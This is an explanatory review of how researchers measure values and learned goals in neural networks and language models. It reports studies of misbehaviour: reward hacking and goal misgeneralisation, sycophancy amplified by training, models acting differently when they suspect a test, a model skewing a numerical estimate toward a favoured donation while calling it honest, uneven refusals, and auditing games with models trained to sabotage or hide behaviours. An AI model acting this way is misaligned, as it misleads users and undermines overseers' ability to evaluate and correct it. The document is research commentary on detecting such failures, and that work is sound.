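### What an average effect hides

When a network chooses between short descriptions, a researcher can avoid rewriting by generating the descriptions from randomly chosen attributes. Political scientists call this a conjoint experiment. They show people pairs of imaginary candidates whose sex, party, age and other attributes vary independently, and ask which one they would vote for. The Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, has a similar design. Researchers have also given its dilemmas to language models.

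Random assignment removes several of the problems from earlier sections. The attributes are uncorrelated by design, so their weights are stable and one attribute's weight doesn't include another's effect. The researcher knows each attribute exactly, so there is no measurement error. Researchers usually report the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is how much the chance of being chosen rises when one attribute changes, averaged over all the other attributes, the opponents and the respondents.

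But the average can point the opposite way from what most respondents prefer, as Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, showed. Imai (2020), in *Discussion*, reproduces their example, which has five voters and four candidates:

| Rank | Three of the voters | Two of the voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Republican man | Democratic woman |
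| 2 | Republican woman | Republican woman |
| 3 | Democratic man | Democratic man |
| 4 | Democratic woman | Republican man |

Three of the five voters prefer a man to a woman of the same party. Yet across all possible contests, men receive 14 of a possible 30 votes and women receive 16 of 30, so being male has an AMCE of −1/15, or about −7 percentage points. The three voters who prefer men care more about party than sex, and rank men only one place higher on average. The other two care more about sex than party, and rank women two places higher. Because the AMCE combines the direction of a preference with its strength, the two voters' stronger preference for women outweighs the three voters' weaker preference for men.

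Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues accept the arithmetic but defend the measure in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*. The AMCE correctly gives an attribute's average effect on a candidate's share of the vote, which is what most election researchers study. They also argue that the strength of a preference should count. Most people might prefer a right-handed candidate, all else equal, but hardly anyone would let handedness decide their vote. Imai concludes that the two sides disagree about which quantity is useful, not about method, and that the dispute disappears if the attributes and the voters' characteristics don't interact.

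For a network, prompts, wordings or characters take the place of voters. Suppose a reward model slightly penalises length on 60% of prompts but rewards it so strongly on the other 40% that the average effect is positive. A report that the model rewards length would be wrong for most prompts. That report could also mislead about training, because a language model trained on these scores can learn to write briefly for some prompts and at length for others.

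The average also depends on which combinations of attributes the researcher includes. In *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022) point out that most experiments give every combination equal weight, however rare it is in reality. Suppose a reward model adds a point for a confident tone when an answer is correct and subtracts a point when it's wrong. If half the answers are correct, a confident tone has an average effect of 0. If 90% are correct, the effect is 0.8, and if 10% are correct, it is −0.8. All three are accurate causal effects for the same network. RATE's estimates also depend on the mix of answers, since it averages over whatever is in the dataset, and the regression weights in Birnbaum's neuroticism data depended on the mix of cases in the same way.

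Researchers who survey people have to average an attribute's effect over the other attributes, partly because they can't collect enough answers to do otherwise. Bansak and colleagues calculate that eight two-valued attributes allow about 16,000 contests between a man and a woman, so a survey of 1,000 people who each answer 20 questions gets little more than one answer per contest. Researchers can run a network on every contest many times, so they can report an attribute's effect separately for each combination of the others and see where it disappears or changes sign.

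## When does a measured preference count as a value?

Even a complete record of a network's choices doesn't show why it made them. Suppose a language model reliably chooses whichever outcome saves more animals, so a regression on its choices gives a large weight to the number of animals saved. The model may value animals, or it may be giving the answer a kind person would give, without that preference affecting anything else it does. The weight is the same in both cases, and using a better list of concepts wouldn't distinguish them, so the researcher has to check separately whether the choices reflect a value at all.

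### Construct validity

Psychologists face this problem constantly, because nobody can observe a trait such as generosity directly. A measure has construct validity if it reflects the property it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who proposed testing a measure by checking a set of relationships that a theory predicts. A theory of generosity might predict that people with high scores on a questionnaire give more to charity and share more when nobody is watching, and that their scores don't depend on their vocabulary. If these predictions hold, they support both the questionnaire and the theory. If one fails, either the questionnaire or the theory may be wrong.

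In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned part of this idea into a procedure in which researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods. Different measures of the same trait should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should agree much less (discriminant validity).

For example, suppose a researcher scores 100 language models on concern for animals and concern for privacy. One method is a series of choices between two outcomes, and the other is a set of simulated jobs in which the models can act. These are two invented sets of correlations that the researcher might find:

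| Pair of scores | If the scores reflect values | If the scores reflect the method |
|---|---|---|
| Animals by choices, animals by actions | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Privacy by choices, privacy by actions | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Animals by choices, privacy by choices | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Animals by actions, privacy by actions | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Animals by choices, privacy by actions | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Privacy by choices, animals by actions | 0.10 | 0.10 |

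The middle column supports the claim that the researcher measured two values, because the highest correlations are between different measures of the same concern. In the right-hand column, the highest correlations are between different concerns measured the same way, perhaps because some models tend to pick whichever option sounds more virtuous. A researcher who used only the choices could find both scores almost perfectly repeatable and never notice the problem.

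With a single network, the researcher compares options instead of models. They measure the same options by two methods and check whether both rank them alike. They also need to rule out other properties that might explain the agreement, such as how familiar each option is.

Developers of tests for language models often skip such checks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, and most of these benchmarks test abilities, not values. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers accepted as evidence an argument that the design better captured what users want. About a third compared their benchmark with others that measure similar phenomena, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

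### What coherent choices show

Mazeika and colleagues had more evidence than the rarity of preference cycles when they concluded that value systems had emerged in language models. They had 23 models choose among 500 outcomes, usually asking each question ten times. In larger models, the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately, and the utility of a gamble was closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its possible results, as rational choice theory requires.

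The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is some convergent evidence because the models were no longer forced to choose between "A" and "B", but they were still only stating a choice.

A model can rank options coherently without valuing the ones it ranks highest. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rank possible donation recipients alphabetically, and the models did so almost perfectly. That ranking is coherent, but it doesn't show that the models value names beginning with A.

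In the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between two fitted utilities depends only on how consistently the model chooses one option over the other. If a model picks A over B 99% of the time, the gap is 4.6. The model could do so because A matters much more to it, or because it hardly distinguishes the two and almost always breaks the tie in the same way, so a large gap doesn't show that the preference is strong.

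This affects one of the paper's most striking results, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To calculate such exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country,

utility of saving N lives = a × ln(N) + b

where a is how strongly the choices respond to the number of lives and b is the utility of saving one life. If a is the same for both countries, the number of American lives equal in utility to one Japanese life is

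exp((b for Japan − b for the United States) / a)

A difference of 0.23 between the two values of b gives an exchange rate of 1.26 when a is 1, but 10 when a is 0.1. A rate of 10 can therefore come from a strong preference between countries or from choices that barely respond to how many people are saved.

### Adding a neutral answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the ranking of countries depended on forcing GPT-4o to choose. They had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 of the same countries, two countries at a time, on two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" in every comparison, so all 11 had the same score.

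The difference would change the result of a concept regression. With the four-point scores, a researcher who regressed a country's rank on concepts such as its average income might find a large weight. With the five-point scores, there is no variation to predict, so every concept would have a weight of zero.

Mazeika and colleagues noticed that models without a clear preference often give the same letter whichever option it stands for, and that averaging over both orders turns these answers into a 50% chance for each option. But averaging can't remove a tie-break that depends on the options' content. If an indifferent model always picks the poorer country, that country wins in both orders and gets a higher utility.

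GPT-4o may still value some lives more than others despite its neutral answers. Developers train chatbots to avoid ranking people by nationality, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such a preference when asked outright. Answers on the five-point scale might reflect that training, while the four-point scale bypasses it. Finding out whether the neutral answers reflect the model's values or its training would require a different kind of measure, such as whether it divides a medical budget unequally between countries without being asked to compare them.

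Khan and colleagues found other effects of format. On 180 questions from international opinion surveys, they reversed the order of the answer options or asked for the answer's text instead of its number. These changes often shifted the five models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data. In another test, the models compared job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions.

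By contrast, Mazeika and colleagues reported that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were highly stable when the questions were translated into six other languages, contained typing errors, were rephrased, had relabelled options or came after pages of software code. All these versions forced a choice, so none tested what happens when the model can decline.

Stability across wordings also depends on how much the options differ. Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and a change of wording is unlikely to reverse a preference between those two. Suppose each wording adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the measured utilities. If the true utilities have a standard deviation of 1, the utilities measured under two wordings correlate at 0.92, but among similar options with a standard deviation of only 0.2, they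 correlate at 0.31. High stability over a wide range of outcomes is therefore weak evidence that a ranking of countries or religions is stable.

### Do preferred outcomes improve the work?

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model works harder when doing so could bring about an outcome it prefers, as one might expect if it valued that outcome.

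*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post, discusses an experiment that elicited choices from seven models about religions, animal species, countries and government policies. For the first three groups, each outcome was a number of lives saved. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. The post describes many of the preferences as sensible, such as favoring elephants over cockroaches. Others were disturbing, such as valuing atheists and Muslims much more highly than Christians.

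Each model then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt presented the task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The researchers ran each task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and once with one from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the promised outcome. The same procedure tested several other changes to the prompt:

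| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Added exhortation to do well | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Preferred outcomes did not produce reliably better work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the exhortation did in 25. The exhortation also lengthened the incident reports by an average of 66 words, while preferred outcomes added fewer than two.

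Zhou and Ackerman tested several other explanations. The models were capable of writing better texts, because the exhortation improved them. Larger gaps in utility did not produce larger differences in quality, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 people made no difference compared with a competition with no stated reward. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help either. They conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of desires that motivate behaviour in other settings, and that preferences which look misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern.

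### Must a value show as effort?

The experiment is strong evidence against one specific prediction. To conclude that the model doesn't have this value, we must also assume that it treats the sponsor's promise as real, or at least responds to it as if it were, and that it has no stronger reason to work equally well for everyone. A human translator may care far more about one client's cause than another's and still give both the same quality of work. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may similarly suppress their preferences when a task involves helping a user.

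The result for harmful causes supports that possibility. Models wrote worse texts when success would fund something harmful, so a promised consequence can affect the quality of their work. But most comparisons between preferred and dispreferred outcomes were between two good things, since even the low-ranked outcomes about animals, countries and religions involved saving lives. A model would produce both results if it followed a rule of doing its normal work for any acceptable cause and worse work for a bad one, and that rule might itself reflect a value.

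The exhortation is also a limited comparison because it is a direct request for better work. It shows that the models can write better and that the judges notice. But no promised reward in the experiment improved the work, so the results don't show whether these particular preferences have no motivating force or whether such promises are a poor way to motivate a language model.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, measured effort differently and found a link with preferences. They told models to send bitcoin to a recipient through a tool that always returned an error, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. Separately, they asked how much the model liked the idea of a donation to each recipient. The correlation between liking and the number of attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

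These correlations come from at most 17 recipients, so they are imprecise. Some recipients were also political organisations, and a model might give up sooner on a controversial payment out of caution rather than dislike of the recipient. Still, the result makes it risky to infer from essay quality alone that measured preferences never affect effort.

A value can also affect an answer's content without affecting how well it is written. In another of Betley and colleagues' experiments, the user asked how many spots all living giraffes have in total, and added that an estimate on one side of a threshold would trigger a donation to a good cause, while an estimate on the other side would trigger a donation to a bad one. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side helped the good cause. In one case, where an estimate below 40 million would trigger the good donation, Claude Opus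 4.6 began with 54 million and revised the figure step by step to 36 million. Its summarised reasoning repeatedly described the estimates as honest. Judges who compared only the quality of the writing could easily miss such a bias.

### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Slama and colleagues compared one measured ranking with several kinds of behaviour, in separate conversations. They derived the ranking from choices between all pairs of 72 possible recipients of donations, then correlated it with five other measures for each of their five models:

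| Measure compared with the ranking | Correlations across the five models |
|---|---|
| The model's direct ranking of 36 recipients | 0.91 to 0.92 |
| Advice on which of two recipients to donate to | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Advice on how to divide $100,000 | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Willingness to give donation advice without refusing | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Accuracy when correct answers earn the recipient money | −0.24 to 0.64 |

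The correlations generally fall as the measures become less alike. Asking which charity a user should support is very close to asking which one the model prefers, so the high correlation for advice adds little new evidence. The refusals are more informative. The researchers had to repeat their requests more often when the recipients ranked lower, even though they had not asked the models to express a preference by refusing.

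The effect on accuracy was small even where it was clearest. One model answered 89.5% of reading questions correctly for its favourite recipients and 88.9% for its least favourite. On harder tasks in which the model used software tools, the researchers found no difference, but they tested only ten recipients and say they could have missed a small effect.

These results show that the measured ranking predicts advice, and to some extent refusals, about donations. That already matters to someone who asks for advice and expects a neutral answer. But it is a narrower claim than "the model values this charity", because the results don't show that the model would favour the charity when doing other work.

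### Ruling out other explanations

Agreement between methods can also come from something other than the intended value. Betley and colleagues asked models to rate 100 leisure activities, then asked them in new conversations to choose completely at random between two activities for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity. The test is demanding because the user had asked the model to ignore its preferences.

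When GPT-5.5 could look up the exact time as a source of randomness, the correlation was still 0.53, because the model often decided how to convert the time into a choice only after seeing it. The correlation fell to 0.14 when the model had a tool that simulated a coin flip.

The preference ratings might reflect what the model considers good for the user rather than what it prefers itself. To test this, Betley and colleagues also asked how much each activity would benefit the user. The preference ratings usually predicted the model's picks better, but for Claude Opus 4.8 at one reasoning setting the benefit ratings did. Because the two sets of ratings were highly correlated, another case of collinearity, the researchers could not rule out that the preference ratings measure perceived benefit to the user. Activities that the model likes but considers bad for the user, or the reverse, would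 best distinguish the two explanations.

Beliefs can also look like values. A model might recommend one charity because it believes the charity saves more lives per dollar, although it gives equal weight to every life. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, address this by asking a model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then finding the costs that best explain the decisions. For example, suppose a model recommends treatment whenever the probability of a disease is above 20%. At that threshold, the two possible mistakes have the same expected cost:

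0.2 × (cost of missing the disease) = 0.8 × (cost of needless treatment)

The model therefore weights a missed disease four times as heavily as needless treatment. If its real threshold were 50%, it would weight the two equally. A researcher who looked only at which patients the model treated could mistake a high estimate of risk for a heavy weight on missed diseases.

### What models report about themselves

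Researchers often measure values more simply, by giving a model a questionnaire. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making (2026)* describes studies that compared models' stated values with their choices or actions and found substantial differences. The models may have no stable values, or the questions may have been about the wrong thing.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) raises the second possibility. Much of the earlier work used broad personality traits, such as conscientiousness, which predict specific actions only weakly even in people. It also often measured the trait and the behaviour in separate conversations with poorly matched contexts. The paper therefore compares those traits with the theory of planned behaviour, which uses the intention to do one particular thing and predicts people's actions much better.

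Asking a model about a specific situation, such as whether to tell a customer about a minor defect in a product, predicts what it will do there much more clearly than its agreement with "I value honesty". But a close match between measure and behaviour can make the test too easy, as with Slama and colleagues' donation advice, where the two were nearly the same question. If a measure predicts only answers to near-copies of its own questions, the researcher has measured a specific habit. Calling it a value requires showing that the measure also predicts behaviour in situations that look different but involve the same principle.

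Betley and colleagues use "value" in roughly this sense, for preferences that reflect general principles, but they don't assume that a model acts on them in every context. Zhou and Ackerman look for something that motivates a model, while Mazeika and colleagues give great weight to coherence. A model could pass one of these tests and fail another, so the three papers' conclusions conflict less than their titles suggest.

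### When a model suspects a test

These measures could all fail together if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Slama and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study because the models may have inferred that the prompts came from researchers, though it is unclear how this would have affected the results. They cite 2025 work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reporting that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognised alignment evaluations. Normal requests don't look like a bare instruction to choose between saving a child and preserving a model's weights, or a prompt saying that a sponsor will save 1,000 lives if an essay wins a competition.

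Suppose a model picks the more ethical option 95% of the time when it suspects a test and 60% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of a researcher's prompts, the researcher will measure

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%

If the network has the same suspicion in only 10% of ordinary conversations, the rate there will be 63.5%. Asking more test questions would make the estimate of 91.5% more precise but no closer to 63.5%.

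Using a second method doesn't necessarily help. If the model recognises the choices and the simulated jobs as tests equally easily, this affects its behaviour in both. The two methods then share an error, and can agree closely about behaviour that occurs only in tests.

Betley and colleagues made some of their prompts informal to resemble messages from real users. That probably makes the prompts look less like tests, but a researcher still has to check whether signs of a test affect the model's choices. One way is to compare its choices when its reasoning mentions a possible test with its choices when it doesn't. This comparison can mislead, because a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, and the prompts that lead it to mention a test may differ from the others in many ways that also affect the choice. Adding and removing signs of a test while keeping the decision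 the same would give better evidence.

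## How can these errors give false confidence about what a network has learned to pursue?

A measurement may not hold in ordinary use if the model behaves differently in tests or if further training changes the answers being scored. A researcher fits a concept regression to the answers available at the time of an audit. If developers then train a language model against the reward model, the language model's new answers may be quite unlike those in the audit.

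Suppose that, in the invented example, the language model learns to make its answers three standard deviations longer without making them any more helpful. The actual change in the score is very different from what two of the earlier regressions predict:

| Rule | R² on the original answers | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| True rule | 0.80 | +3.0 |
| Regression on helpfulness and a length measure with a reliability of 0.8 | 0.71 | +1.3 |
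| Regression on helpfulness alone | 0.65 | 0 |

The difference could hardly have shown up in the original answers, because practically no sample contains an answer that has average helpfulness but is three standard deviations longer than average. The length of such an answer is almost seven standard deviations away from what its helpfulness would predict.

During training, the score rises by 3 points while the responses get much longer but no more helpful. A developer who sees the score rise and trusts the regression on helpfulness alone, with its weight of 0.9, will infer that helpfulness has risen by 3.3 standard deviations and keep training.

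### When a correlation does predict what training will do

Correlations don't always break down under training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief, and their result applies to any behaviour. Developers usually reward high scores while penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(β × score), where β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. When β is small,

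change in a behaviour ≈ β × covariance of the behaviour with the score

The covariance is calculated across the starting model's answers to the same prompt, and it doesn't matter whether the behaviour causes the score. In the invented example, the covariance is 1 for length and 0.9 for helpfulness. Because selecting long answers also selects helpful ones, weak training raises helpfulness almost as much as length, even though helpfulness doesn't affect the reward model's score. The simple correlation correctly predicts this rise in helpfulness, which the causally correct weight of 0 would miss. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, the gap in score between agreeing and correcting answers predicted the direction in which the model's behaviour drifted.

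This forecast requires correlations among answers to the same prompt. If long answers are more helpful only because difficult questions get answers that are both longer and more helpful, choosing the longest answer to any one question won't make the response more helpful.

Stronger selection also depends more on extreme scores than on the average. Suppose a developer generates several answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Half of the model's answers flatter the user. Of these, 98% score −1 and 2% score 5, while the others always score 0. On average, flattery lowers the score by 0.88. Keeping the best of 4 answers cuts the share of flattering answers to about 10%, but keeping the best of 100 raises it to 63%, because a batch that large usually contains one of the rare high scorers. A regression on ordinary answers would give flattery a negative weight, which correctly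 describes its average effect but would mislead a developer into expecting less flattery when choosing from 100.

### Goals that came apart after training

The classic demonstrations are several years old and come from simple games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that also introduced the maze agent, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a platform game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still dodged obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something that only coincided with the intended goal in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin experiment to explain how models can become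 misaligned.

An agent's success rate can make it seem to value a goal much more than it does. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper, calculated that an agent that ignored the coin completely would still run into it 55.5% of the time. The normally trained agent collected it only 3.6 percentage points more often, so its success rate of about 59% reflects almost no interest in coins.

The agents also had a part that estimated future reward, much like AlphaZero's value head. Langosco and colleagues averaged its estimates over 950 images and found that they were much higher at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was visible. A regression fitted to training levels could not have shown this, because the coin and the end wall always appeared together. A regression fitted to levels with the coin in varied places would correctly give the coin a weight near zero.

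Even then, the weights would not show what the agent pursued. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the value estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent kept going right and walked through it all 114 times it got there. The part of the network that estimated value had learned to favour the wall, while the part that chose moves had learned to go right. The value estimate is more closely tied to behaviour in AlphaZero, whose search uses it to pick moves. For other agents, someone has to check that the two agree.

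More varied training largely fixed the problem in CoinRun. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coin over the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. Variety also matters in testing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) distinguishes levels where the intended goal and its substitute require the same behaviour from levels where they require different behaviour. In two environments with cheese, agents did well on the first kind under every training method and every mix of training levels, so good results there didn't show which goal an agent had learned.

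Reward models can make the same mistake when they learn from people's choices. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models for simulated robots on 52,326 comparisons between pairs of attempts. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true reward:

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the true reward | Success with the learned reward |
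|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 82.7% | 10.0% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 99.0% | 60.3% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 97.0% | 1.3% |

In the feeding task, most attempts approached the mouth from the front, so the distance to the mouth was almost interchangeable with a signed version that turns negative behind the head. The reward model learned to give higher scores to lower values of the signed version, and it therefore scored a spoon behind the head even higher than a spoon at the mouth. This is collinearity again, but inside the reward model rather than in a researcher's regression. In all three tasks, the failing robots scored higher on the learned reward than the successful robots did, so they weren't simply bad at maximising it. Training had taken them to positions where the two distances differed.

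### Newer examples, including language models

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, adapted the coin experiment for language models. They trained models on four-option school maths problems where the correct option was always A, so solving the problem and simply choosing A earned the same reward. They then tested the models with the options shuffled. Training on the biased problems cut Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy from 82% to 31% and raised its share of A answers from 26% to 94%. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, so the same rewards can produce different goals in different networks.

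Some models worked out the right answer and then chose A anyway. A language-model judge found correct reasoning followed by a wrong choice in 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers, although a simpler check for the right number in the reasoning gave a figure of only 19%. Someone who read only the reasoning could have concluded that the model was still trying to solve the problems.

The researchers then trained the models on shuffled problems to undo the damage, with uneven results. Two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time on a small set of questions about other subjects. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a similar explanation for a broader effect, in which a model trained to write insecure code becomes misaligned on unrelated questions. The explanation is that training can't separate what made the task learnable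 from what merely came along with it.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used mazes to study which of several coinciding goals an agent learns. They rewarded agents for reaching an object such as a red cross, then had them choose between pairs of other objects. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore coherent, although training had never determined how they should choose between those objects.

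Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour. But an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so which feature has more influence can differ between experiments. Brown and Young also found that preferences from an early stage of training persisted after a later stage with a different goal. A researcher who examines behaviour only in the latest training environment could miss these preferences.

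### Why more data may not identify the goal

In the original CoinRun levels, the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end wall" are rewarded in exactly the same cases. More levels of that kind would not help anyone tell the two goals apart, but a single level with the coin in the middle might. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalises this kind of ambiguity and proves that training under it may produce an agent that pursues the unintended goal in other settings.

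In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study how to infer a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing that can happen. For several kinds of data, they work out which reward functions would still be possible with an infinite amount of it. One kind is how much future reward an agent expects from every action in every situation. Knowing all of this still doesn't identify the reward function, even though it is more than anyone could learn from a concept regression on a value head with an R² of 1.

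For example, suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability. One agent's goal gives it 1 point for either outcome, while another's gives it 10 points for X and −8 for Y.

| Goal | X | Y | Average if Y happens half the time | Average if Y happens 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lopsided | 10 | −8 | 1 | −6.2 |

While X and Y are equally likely, both agents expect 1 point from the action and behave identically. If Y becomes more common and doing nothing is worth 0, the agent with the steady goal still takes the action, but the other agent avoids it. Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger version, showing that wherever outcome probabilities differ between the old and new environments, the old data are compatible with any average reward.

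The ambiguity is often harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best, and most kinds of data are enough to choose good actions in the environment they came from. Data from several environments rule out more candidates. The theorem is also a worst-case result that depends on allowing the reward to vary with an action's outcome. It means that behaviour in the old environment can't rule out a strange goal, but it doesn't show that a network is likely to have one. Training tends to favour some goals over others, as the experiments with shapes and colours showed, but researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

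### Audits with a known answer

To find out how often an auditing method succeeds, researchers need networks whose objectives they already know. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden objective or habit, and auditors try to discover it. In a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, the model secretly pursued high scores from reward models. Three of four human teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* then gave the same challenge to AI agents. A single agent won 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the win rate to 42%. Searching the model's training data and examining its internals were both key to winning.

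One game with one model is a narrow test, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator could always chat with the model, and in most versions it had one extra tool:

| Extra tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
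| Varied texts for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Varied prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Varied openings that the model must use for its answers | 51.6% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Tools that read or change activations helped most on the easiest models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the strongest training against confessing, they made the investigator slightly worse. The attempt to increase honesty backfired because models admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them. The investigator makes ten guesses and succeeds if any one is right, so the success rate doesn't measure how often it wrongly accuses a model.

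How researchers plant a behaviour also affects whether tools can find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) taught models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in seven ways. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the tools' success at finding it still varied widely. Quirks were often harder to find when they were mixed into the model's ordinary preference training, which is closer to how unwanted behaviour might arise in practice. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise warn that benchmarks based on one way of training risk "building false confidence in tools that fail on harder targets".

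Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour that nobody had planted in the model. For instance, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut this to 1 in 30, so the names had caused most of the errors. The researchers collected many such cases and had an AI predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Output from three tools for reading activations did not improve its predictions. That output usually mentioned both the concept and the behaviour, but for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect did one tool's output include the claim that the concept caused the behaviour.

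Averages can hide evidence of what a model pursues, as an audit at Anthropic shows. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, with scores for each. A researcher who read some of the highest-scoring transcripts classified all five models correctly. The automated summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs, although the other two had said openly in some transcripts that they intended to sabotage the work. The models had not been trained to hide their aims, so this was a fairly easy case. A concept regression has the same risk, because its weights summarise thousands of outputs and a few alarming ones barely change them.

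*AuditBench* did not include concept regression among its tools, so the method has no comparable success rate. The results do suggest combining it with searching the training data, prompting the model in unusual ways, and reading individual outputs.

### False alarms

A researcher can also raise a false alarm about a concept that the network ignores, such as the microscope border in the tests of ICON. False alarms waste time, and acting on them can do damage.

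In the earlier case, the reward model responds only to helpfulness, but noisy helpfulness ratings lead the regression to give length a weight of 0.51. A developer who believes this weight might subtract 0.51 points for each unit of length. The corrected reward model would then penalise length, which the original ignored. Because longer answers tend to be more helpful, Shapira and colleagues' formula implies that weak training on the corrected score improves helpfulness only 54% as fast as training on the original. RATE's smaller estimates of length bias suggest that real developers also risk overcorrecting for length.

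Or suppose a researcher tests whether a model prefers harmful actions. Mishra and colleagues gave the option-A models a choice between a harmful action and honest work. Qwen2.5-1.5B picked the harmful action in 84% of samples when it was option A and in none when it was option B. A researcher who tested only one order would wrongly conclude either that the model had a dangerous preference or that it reliably avoided harm, when it was mostly responding to the letter. This was a single prompt, but it shows why a test needs to put the harmful action in both positions.

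When a network responds to only a few of the concepts on a long list, a regression can easily flag more concepts wrongly than correctly. If the network responds to 5 of 100 concepts, and the regression flags 80% of those and 10% of the others, it will flag about 4 concepts correctly and 9 or 10 wrongly. About 70% of its flags will be wrong, and it will miss one of the concepts the network responds to.

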